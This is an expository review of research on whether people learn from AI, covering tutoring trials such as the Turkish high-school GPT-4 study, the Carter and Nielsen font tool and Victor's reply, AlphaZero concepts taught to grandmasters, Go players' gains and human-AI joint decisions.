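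Retrieval practice also needs software around the model to track what each learner knows from week to week. Baillifard, Gabella and colleagues (2024), in *Effective learning with a personal AI tutor*, used an earlier model, GPT-3, to turn neuroscience course materials into short questions. Their app kept a running estimate of what each of 51 students had grasped.

### How much human tutoring achieves

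In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor had scored two standard deviations higher than pupils in an ordinary class. That would put the average tutored pupil above 98% of the class. Developers of AI tutors often cite this result and hope to match it at low cost.

Bloom took his estimate that tutoring raises scores by about two standard deviations from experiments by two of his doctoral students, in which pupils studied an unfamiliar topic for about three weeks. Some pupils had a tutor and some learned in an ordinary class. A third group learned in a class of about thirty but had to pass a quiz on each unit, with extra help until they did. This group scored one standard deviation higher than the ordinary class, so about half of the effect did not require a personal tutor. The tutored pupils also had to get 90% on their quizzes before moving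 on, while the third group needed only 80%.

In a 2011 review of decades of tutoring experiments, Kurt VanLehn found that human tutors had an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations. The effect was 0.76 for computer programs that responded to each step of a pupil's working, but only 0.31 for programs that responded just to the final answer. All of these programs predate chatbots, which now let a teacher set up a computer tutor for almost any subject in an afternoon.

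Human tutoring has smaller effects when schools organise it on a large scale. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a pooled estimate of 0.29 standard deviations for structured tutoring programmes, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. It also cites a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes of all kinds. An AI tutor that reached 0.29 would be doing well, even if it were advertised as achieving two standard deviations.

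### An unrestricted assistant and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that people cite most often against AI in schools. It tested two versions of the same model with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, then pupils practised on problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

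The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a chat window running GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guided tutor, which was GPT-4 with longer instructions.

Bastani and colleagues printed both sets of instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They told the unrestricted assistant to tutor the pupil too, but in the next sentence they told it to follow the pupil's instructions carefully. Pupils most often typed "What is the answer?", and the assistant gave them an answer.

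The guided tutor was instructed to ask what the pupil had done so far before helping. It was then to give as little information as possible, add more if the pupil was still stuck, and never reveal the full solution. It could confirm a correct answer, but was to ask for an explanation if the pupil had reached the answer without guidance. Teachers at the school also wrote out the solution to each problem and the mistakes they expected. For a problem about parallel lines, for example, they warned that a pupil might read the slope of 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 as 2 instead of 2/3, and told the tutor how to respond.

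| How pupils practised | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

The unrestricted assistant had an assisted gain of about 14 points and a retained gain of about −5. The guided tutor had an assisted gain of 36 points and a retained gain of almost exactly zero. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected the guided tutor to beat the textbook (*High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*).

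The assistant's mistakes don't seem to explain why pupils who used the unrestricted version did worse in the exam. It made many: when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But every exam problem resembled a practice problem, and pupils did no worse on the exam problems where the assistant's reasoning on the practice version had tended to be wrong. During practice, arithmetic slips in its answers lowered pupils' scores about as much as errors of reasoning did, although pupils of that age should have spotted the slips. Both findings suggest that many pupils were copying answers without reading them. If so, a more accurate model would raise practice scores further, but pupils would still do worse in the exam because they would still be copying.

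The exam came minutes after the practice, so the trial doesn't show what pupils remembered a month later. Unlike the assistant, the guided tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, and we can't tell how much each change contributed. Pupils in the textbook classes practised the same problems, so the guided tutor was compared with a reasonable lesson rather than with no practice at all.

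### Trials in which learners gained

Kestin's physics tutor produced one of the largest gains so far. At Harvard, 194 students took two lessons in consecutive weeks, one at home with the AI tutor and one in a class where they worked on problems together, guided by an instructor. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 with the class, even though most students spent less than an hour with the tutor. With other factors held constant, the difference between the tutor and the class was 0.63 standard deviations.

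Kestin and colleagues tested students straight after each lesson, on material that took an hour to learn. They had final scores from 174 students after the class but only 142 after the AI lesson. If the students who didn't finish the AI lesson at home were less able or less keen, their missing scores made the tutor look more effective than it was.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports an experiment by Google and the British education company Eedi in which human tutors supervised an AI. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil got the first question on a mathematics topic wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. Some chats were with a human tutor alone. In the others, Google's teaching model LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved, changed or replaced it.

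Pupils' answers to the first question on the next topic were used to test whether they had learned anything they could carry forward. They got it right 66.2% of the time after help from the supervised AI, 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The AI's advantage over hints is fairly secure, but its advantage over human tutors is less certain, because the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.4 percentage points in the tutors' favour to 12.4 in the AI's.

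The tutors let about three-quarters of the AI's messages through unchanged, and a later check found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. The tutors most often stepped in because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. An unsupervised version might therefore do worse, especially with pupils who are free to quit.

*Learning Not Cheating* (2025), by Benjamin Lira and colleagues, reports a different result for writing. Adults practised writing cover letters, some alone and some with an AI tool that could improve their drafts. Those who practised with the tool put in less effort but later wrote better letters without it, and a second experiment found an advantage a day later. Seeing a letter written by AI, with no chance to edit it, helped about as much as using the tool.

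That is how a worked example helps. Someone who has seen a good cover letter can imitate its structure in the next one, but seeing the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 doesn't help them solve the next fraction problem. The experiments don't show that the example had to come from AI, since a good letter from a careers guide might have worked as well. They also provide little evidence about kinds of writing that don't follow a pattern.

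Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use only the rest of the internet. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, though this difference was not quite large enough to rule out chance. Graders also gave somewhat higher marks to the essays the ChatGPT group wrote without AI that week.

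This was an ordinary chatbot with no teaching instructions, like the one that did harm in Turkey. One likely reason the results differed is what the students were learning. The Turkish pupils' teacher had already explained the method and they needed to practise it, but the chatbot did the work for them. The Middlebury students needed explanations of something new, and most often asked the chatbot for them. They also knew that they would be tested without AI and that correct answers would earn them tickets in a prize draw.

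Two larger trials, both published in 2026, lasted longer. For *Teaching with Gemini*, Google and Fab AI enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. They asked teachers in half the classes to use Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini, in every second lesson for eight weeks. Those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. Each group had only 24 classes, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about half a standard deviation.

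Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* described this result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies that a typical year adds between 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. The gain therefore looks large in years mostly because the pupils usually learn so little in a year. That is a good reason to want better teaching there, but the same tutor wouldn't save a year and a half in a school where pupils learn faster.

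The largest trial let instructors design the AI. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes over three semesters. They helped each instructor build what that instructor thought would suit the students, and randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. Some instructors built tutors that set practice questions before exams. Others built coaches that answered questions with questions, or simulated clients whom students had to interview.

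Students in the classes with AI did better in exams they took without it, by 0.26 or 0.32 standard deviations depending on whether the analysis counts classes or students. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Sungu, had also run the Turkish trial, so the difference in results is not simply a dispute between enthusiasts and sceptics. But the margin of error again includes effects close to zero, and Li and colleagues cannot say which designs worked. Some of the gain may come from instructors' planning, because an instructor who spends weeks building a simulated client also spends them thinking about how to teach the subject. A fairer test of the AI would have given the waiting instructors the same help to redesign their courses without AI.

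AI can also coach people in other skills. Fan cites a trial published in 2026 in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. Gains that large are more common when the test closely resembles the practice, so it would be useful to check whether the participants' friends also noticed an improvement.

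### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the comparison group did | When the test came | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, unrestricted assistant | Same problems with textbook and notes | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani, guided tutor | Same problems with textbook and notes | Same session | −0.01 |
| Kestin | A class that solved problems together | Straight after the lesson | +0.63 |
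| Contractor and Reyes | Same task using the internet without AI | One week later | +0.21 |
| Google and Fab AI | Mathematics lessons without Guided Learning | After eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Li | The same kinds of course before AI | Exams during the course | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations. The experiments made such different comparisons that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. A school that already has good human tutors, for example, needs to know whether AI is better than they are, and the Eedi trial doesn't settle that. The trial gives a clearer answer to a school whose pupils now get only written hints. In another experiment that Contractor and Reyes describe, Chung and colleagues compared an AI tutor that adapted the order of its problems with the same tutor using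 a fixed order. That comparison can show whether adapting the order helps, but not whether pupils should have the tutor at all.

Claims that AI is "as good as" a human tutor need particular care. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and concluded that AI and human tutoring gave equivalent gains. It properly set in advance the largest difference that would count as equivalent, 0.25 standard deviations. But human tutoring programmes achieve an average gain of only 0.29, so an AI tutor could fall short of a human by most of a normal tutoring effect and still count as equivalent. In surgical training, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies and found slightly better ratings after AI tutoring than after teaching by experts. The studies included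 268 trainees in total, and the reviewers had low confidence in the result.

The timing of the test matters because students can remember a good answer for an hour after getting help and then forget it. In the first session of the Middlebury experiment, students who had mainly let ChatGPT write for them submitted far better essays than the comparison group. A week later, working alone, they had lost that advantage, while students who had mainly asked for explanations kept most of their lead on the test.

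The smaller gain measured a week later is also easier to trust than the immediate gain. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the ChatGPT group. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody reported or observed any cheating in the second session.

Learners who choose to use a tutor usually differ from those who don't. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, a study of pharmacy students, reports that heavy users of an AI tutor scored higher than light users. Users also scored higher than non-users, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A significant difference wouldn't have shown that the tutor raised scores, because students who open a tutor seven times before an exam would probably have studied anyway. The study therefore can't show that the tutor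 produces a gain close to the two standard deviations Bloom reported for one-to-one tutoring.

The comparison between students who asked ChatGPT for explanations and those who asked for text has the same weakness as the comparison between hints and answers in Liu's experiments. Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use are more convincing, and Contractor and Reyes found six.

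In four of the six studies, steering people towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores, mostly by between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations. The methods included a tutor that withheld answers, a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In the other two, it made no detectable difference. In one of those, students who were given written advice on how to use AI pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam. So it seems possible to reduce copying without improving learning, and the guided tutor in Turkey may have done this.

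### What to measure

To show that an AI tutor teaches, a proposer needs to measure how much learners have improved at solving new problems some weeks after the lessons end. A comparison group should spend the same number of hours on the best teaching the learners would otherwise have had. For example, a college that trains tax advisers could give half its students, chosen at random, an AI tutor for a term while the others checked the same practice returns with a textbook and a weekly class. A month after the term, all the students would check 40 unfamiliar returns without AI, some of them free of errors. If the tutor had worked, its students would get more of the 40 right than the others.

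Practice scores are misleading if they rise while unassisted scores don't. The college can watch for this during the term by having students check a few returns each week without the tutor. If they get 85% right with the tutor, up from 60% in the first week, but remain at 55% without it, their improvement depends on the tutor. Students' messages to the tutor may show the problem even sooner. In Turkey, students in most conversations with the unrestricted assistant asked for the answer or just copied in the question.

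The college shouldn't rely on asking students whether they are learning. Pupils who used the unrestricted assistant didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. At Middlebury, students who had worked without ChatGPT guessed it would have raised their scores on the later test by about 25 percentage points, more than six times the gain Contractor and Reyes measured.

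## Learning new concepts and representations from AI

The AI tutors in those trials taught things that teachers already knew, such as how to solve an equation or lay out a cover letter. A more ambitious idea is that an AI system could teach people a concept that nobody had before, and that they could keep thinking with it when the system is off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) makes the best-known case for this.

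They distinguish two ideas of what computers are for. In cognitive outsourcing, a person asks a question, such as which move to play in Go, and the computer answers it. In cognitive transformation, the computer gives people new representations (ways of picturing something) and new operations (things to do with the picture), which people come to use in their own heads.

People invented the concepts and representations in Carter and Nielsen's historical examples. In 1637, Descartes explained how to turn geometry into algebra. Someone who knows that x² + y² = 25 describes a circle can work out where a line crosses it by solving an equation, without a machine. In the 1940s, Richard Feynman invented diagrams of how light and matter interact, which physicists used to organise long calculations. Carter and Nielsen also mention Photoshop, whose users think things like "apply the clone stamp to that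 layer", which nobody could have thought before the program existed. That example is weaker because the thought is of little use to anyone without Photoshop.

When Feynman presented his diagrams at a workshop in 1948, they mystified his audience. Physicists preferred Julian Schwinger's more conventional method, which was mathematically equivalent, and only later found that the diagrams were more powerful. Carter and Nielsen conclude that a truly new representation will often seem strange at first, so designers shouldn't insist that beginners find it easy. Short trials can also undervalue such a representation, since a test at the workshop would have favoured Schwinger's method. But many strange ideas are bad, so a designer can't treat her tool's strangeness as evidence that it is good.

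### The font tool

Carter and Nielsen's main example of what AI could contribute is a tool for designing fonts. Describing a letter on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers, one for each pixel. Their colleague James Wexler trained a neural network on more than 50,000 fonts to produce all 4,096 from just 40 numbers, called latent variables. This is possible because letters have so much in common. Almost any random pattern of pixels looks like static, and the network only has to produce the few that look like letters.

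Changing the 40 numbers changes the font, but nobody could guess which ones make it bolder. To find out, Carter and Nielsen averaged each latent variable across a set of bold fonts and a set of ordinary ones, then subtracted the ordinary average from the bold one. If the first variable averaged 1.8 in the bold fonts and 1.2 in the others, for example, the difference would be 0.6. They call the list of 40 differences the bolding vector. To make another font bolder, the tool adds some or all of this vector to the font's 40 numbers and draws the result. Users can make other controls in the same way, for instance by sorting fonts into those with serifs (small strokes at the ends of letters) and those without.

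The font tool does better than simply thickening every line. Thickening a capital A soon fills in the small triangle at the top, making the letter harder to read. The tool lowers the crossbar and thickens the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside, so the triangle stays open. Professional designers do much the same, but nobody programmed this rule into the tool's network.

Carter and Nielsen think users can make the tool's operations part of how they think. This could mean that a user starts to think of fonts as things she can move in a "bold" or "serif" direction, or that she learns the designers' rule about keeping enclosed spaces open. The rule would be more useful for drawing letters by hand.

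She might also learn something false. The font tool roughens the edges of very bold letters and often leaves the tail off a capital Q. Carter and Nielsen describe a similar tool for pictures of faces. Adding a smile with it also made the face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures.

### Victor's reply

The interface designer Bret Victor read a draft of the essay and told its authors by email that he opposed it (Victor, 2017). He asked whether the font tool gives the user the principle behind a bold font or just the bold font itself. He argued that a tool augments people's intelligence only if they come away understanding their field better. By that standard, the font tool doesn't augment intelligence if the network holds the principle and the user never learns it.

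Victor borrowed Alan Kay's comparison between a bicycle, which makes full use of the rider's muscles and takes her further, and a car, which lets them wither. He wrote that the most important question about such a tool is "does it grow the person?" He thought a good book or class could help someone develop an eye for fonts, but a tool for blending other people's designs could not. Some of what he wanted people to learn, such as a font's associations, isn't in the pixels. When he used the font Optima in a design at Apple, his boss told him to stop because Apple was "not an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics".

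He also objected to the long-term goal. If AI systems both discovered and explained the deep principles of a subject, he wasn't sure what would be left for people to do, and he worried that people would lose the ability to find such principles themselves.

In the published essay, Carter and Nielsen concede part of this. They write that the rule about enclosed space is "merely implicit in the model", and that a better tool would find such rules and point them out to the user. They thought such a tool was a long way off.

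Victor's definition is too strict for augmentation in general, because pencil and paper help people multiply 427 by 784 without teaching them anything about numbers. But the definition suits Carter and Nielsen's claim, since someone who has internalised a principle should be able to use it without the tool. So their disagreement with Victor is mostly factual, about whether people know more about letters after using the font tool. The essay reports no test of this.

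A test would be fairly cheap. Three groups of beginners could each spend three hours on bold fonts:

- one group would use the font tool;
- another would have a short lesson from a type designer and then practise with ordinary drawing software;
- the last would practise with the same software and a collection of professional bold fonts to look at, in case the examples alone teach the rule.

A week later, everyone would draw bold versions of unfamiliar letters by hand, perhaps Greek or Cyrillic. Type designers would mark the drawings without knowing who had made them. If people who had used the tool kept the enclosed spaces open more often than people who had only looked at examples, Victor would be wrong about this tool. Otherwise he would be right, even if they had made good fonts with it. Comparing the tool with the lesson would show whether it was a sensible way to spend three hours.

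That wouldn't show whether the larger hope is justified. Carter and Nielsen's long-term test is whether creators widely use such tools and whether artists develop remarkable new styles with them. Wide use wouldn't persuade Victor, since people also widely use cars. A new style would be better evidence, especially if artists kept working in it without the tool.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

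Researchers have come closer to such a test in chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that its network nevertheless represents many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

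They found the concepts in five steps.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 rating points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the other, so these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. The network represents every position as a list of thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights, as many of them zero as possible, that would give the chosen line a higher weighted total than the rejected ones at each step. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.
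3. They checked whether another player could learn it. The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether the concept was new to people, by asking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the weights more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.
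5. They turned each surviving concept into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count. White is better after this exchange, but would have a lost position if the pawn hadn't moved.

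Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, four per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
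| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, without AlphaZero's help during the final test. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is too small. With eight concepts up, two down and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.3. The true average gain could then be anywhere in a range at least as wide as about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

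The more serious problem is that no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to a random mixture of positions. Someone who has just seen a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was wrong will probably distrust the natural move in the next dozen. Answers were marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so this distrust alone could raise the score. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level are less easily influenced because they already look for unusual ideas.

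They did include this comparison when the student was a program. A student trained on a concept's puzzles improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But it also improved more on random positions, so it had learned something broader than the concept. The grandmasters may have done so too.

It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and they admit that it may not be clear what their two examples have in common. Physicists could teach each other Feynman's diagrams, but a grandmaster who has picked up one of these concepts may only be able to pass it on by showing someone the same puzzles.

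The most valuable knowledge in very strong programs may often be the hardest to put into words. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

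### What Go players learned

Go has much larger samples, because professionals have recorded their games for decades. Superhuman programs also arrived suddenly. AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and players could study with similar programs from 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game.

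They judged each move with KataGo, a superhuman program that estimates each side's chance of winning:

quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a player a 52% chance of winning and her own move gives her 49%, her move scores 97. The average quality of moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players can't consult a program during a game, so unless they cheat, these scores measure unassisted performance.

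Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After the programs arrived, that move tended to come earlier in the game. These new moves also improved in quality more than other moves did.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moves within a known sequence, or later in the game | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |
| The first new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

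Before AI, moves that left the known sequences lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points on average, relative to comparable moves that followed them. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points. New moves were still slightly worse, but players lost little by trying them.

A player could achieve some of this by memorising a program's moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a similar program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions and passing them on. Shin and colleagues tried five ways to rule out memorisation as the whole explanation.

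| What they examined | What happened after AI | How memory could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total | Quality still rose | Players may have memorised another program's choice |
| Moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is unlike any earlier one | Quality still rose | Players can reuse a memorised corner pattern in a new game |
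| Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice | Quality still rose | Players may have studied common departures too |
| Only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice | They still came earlier | Players may have got them from another program |
| New moves, after adding 600,000 moves from AI games to the historical record | They still came earlier | Players may have studied different AI games |

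These checks make it very unlikely that players simply memorised whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against players memorising smaller patterns. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, and the same sequence can appear in thousands of different games. A player who learns a better corner sequence from a program will therefore play better moves even in positions nobody has seen before, whether or not she knows why the sequence is better.

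The novelty measure has a related weakness. When players adopt an unfamiliar opening from a program, they soon reach positions with no recorded history, and any move they play there counts as new. Some of the increase in novelty could therefore come from a change in which openings are popular.

The main comparison is also between two periods, so something other than AI could have improved play. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a check on this by Shin and other colleagues. Go players doing military service in South Korea had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that access mattered, although soldiers presumably had less time for any practice.

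Professional Go players may have needed to see an AI program's reasoning as well as its moves to improve. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analysed 1.3 million professional moves and reports that players improved once they could observe both. The reasoning they saw was the continuations the program considered and how it rated them, with no explanation in words. The review reports a similar pattern from a study by Choi and colleagues, in which the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

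The Go results are therefore strong evidence of a lasting gain in skill, but weaker evidence of new concepts. They support Carter and Nielsen's hopes more than the font tool does, but Go players can use a program such as KataGo to evaluate every move, and type designers have no equivalent.

### Mathematicians and AI

Mathematics is a better place to look for concepts that people can state, because mathematicians have to define their terms. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians who study knots. They trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of its geometry. The predictions were better than chance, which suggested a connection nobody had known about. They then found that a few of the measurements mattered most to the network's predictions.

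The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity called the natural slope. Their first guess about how it was related to the signature was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version. Anyone can now use the natural slope without the network. By Victor's standard this is a clear success. It also partly answers his worry about what would be left for people to do, since the mathematicians had to invent the concept and find the proof themselves.

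A more recent case is Terence Tao's 2025 paper *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, which concerns sets that contain, for every point in a space, all the other points on some line through it. Tao wrote that output from two Google systems, AlphaEvolve and Deep Think, inspired his first ideas for the construction, but that the final proofs were entirely human.

Neither case had a comparison without AI, so we can't tell how soon the mathematicians would have had the same ideas otherwise. Both also depended on experts trying to understand the AI's output. If an AI system produces a long proof and a computer verifies it, mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but they may not have learned a new way of thinking about it. To show that someone had learned one, we would have to give them a different problem and see whether they could use the idea there.

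### What to measure

To show that people have learned a concept from AI, a proposer should test them without access to the system on problems that look different from the ones they studied. The test should include problems where the concept applies and similar-looking problems where it doesn't. A comparison group should spend the same time studying the AI system's answers to a mixture of other problems, a control that the chess study lacked.

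Suppose the tax firm's program finds that cafés which under-report their sales buy more milk than their reported sales can explain. The general idea is that a business's supplies limit how much it can have sold. After studying examples from cafés, trainees would check 40 returns from hairdressers, taxi drivers and bakeries a month later. In half of the returns, the supply records would point to missing sales. In the other half, the figures would look just as suspicious, but the file would contain an innocent explanation, such as a flood that ruined the stock. Trainees who had learned the idea would judge more of both kinds correctly than the comparison group.

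The firm could then ask employees who had used the program to explain the concept to colleagues who hadn't, and test those colleagues too. If the colleagues also improved, people would be passing on the concept without the AI.

If trainees do well on cafés but no better than the comparison group on other businesses, they have only copied the program. Another sign of copying is that they use the idea where it doesn't apply, such as by reporting every café that buys a lot of milk, including the one whose fridge broke down in July.

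## Working and deciding jointly with AI

A trainee who phones the café with the broken fridge can correct the program's assessment of the café, even if she has never learned a concept from the program. The program flagged a return she might have overlooked, and she found out something the program couldn't access. If the two regularly do better together than either would alone, they have a joint advantage, whether or not she could do the same work without the program.

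### When a pair can beat both its members

For this to happen, the person and the AI must make different mistakes, and someone must be able to tell which of them is right when they disagree.

Suppose a trainee and a program each decide whether 100 tax returns contain an error, and each is right about 70 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the trainee is no more likely to go wrong on a return that the program gets wrong than on any other. We would then expect these results:

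| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee right | 49 | 21 |
| Trainee wrong | 21 | 9 |

They disagree about 42 returns, and since the answer is either yes or no, one of them is right each time. Someone who always chose correctly between them would score 49 + 42 = 91. If the two made identical mistakes, they would never disagree, and even a perfect judge would score only 70.

When the trainee and the AI make different mistakes, combining their answers raises her score only if she can pick the right answer more often than chance. If she settles each of the 42 disagreements by tossing a coin, she gets 21 right on average and scores 70 again. If she chooses correctly two-thirds of the time, she scores 77.

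Choosing becomes harder as the program improves. In the next table, the trainee alone still scores 70 and the mistakes are still independent.

| Program alone | Best possible score together | Share of disagreements she must settle correctly to match the program |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 91 | 50% |
| 80 | 94 | 63% |
| 90 | 97 | 79% |
| 98 | 99.4 | 95% |

A program that scores 90 is right in most disagreements, so the trainee should usually defer to it, but she has to recognise the cases where it is wrong. Even if she settled three-quarters of the disagreements correctly, she would lower the score from 90 to between 88 and 89.

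### Too much trust and too little

People advised by an AI system can over-trust it, accepting its answer when it is wrong, or under-trust it, rejecting its answer when it is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people used equally accurate AI advice on different tasks. The last column below is the score that perfect choices would have produced if the mistakes were independent.

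| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

People came close to the best possible score on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. A likely explanation is that people who know a subject well can also tell when advice about it is wrong. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI.

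Telling staff to be more sceptical of AI doesn't solve this problem, because it makes them reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. They need to get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or to work in a way that doesn't require them to.

For example, the tax firm could have a trainee and the program judge each return separately, then ask a second trainee, who has seen neither answer, to settle the disagreements. If all three are right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the firm would get 78 of 100 returns right, using 142 human judgments. Replacing the program with a third trainee would give the same accuracy but require 242 human judgments. The procedure works only if the program and the trainees are about equally good. If the program alone got 90 returns right, the procedure would reduce that to 87.

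### What the experiments have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and both together.

| Experiments | Average joint advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
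| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |

The last two rows fit the arithmetic above, because a person who is worse than the AI has to be very good at spotting its mistakes. The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't. That difference may arise because a creative task contains separate jobs, so someone writing a report, for example, can supply the argument and leave the routine paragraphs to the AI.

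In more than 95% of the comparisons, people saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the average mostly reflects the use of AI as an adviser. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. Their average gain was 0.22, again too uncertain to rule out chance.

The average also makes human-AI pairs look slightly worse than they are. When a person and an AI are about equally good, one of them will score higher in a small experiment partly by luck, and the analysis then compares the pair with that higher score.

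The later analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, based almost entirely on different studies, also found an average loss, somewhat larger than the earlier one. Results were better where people and AI had divided the work. Those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, however, so the finding justifies testing the arrangement but doesn't prove that it works. The analysis also relied on AI agents, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

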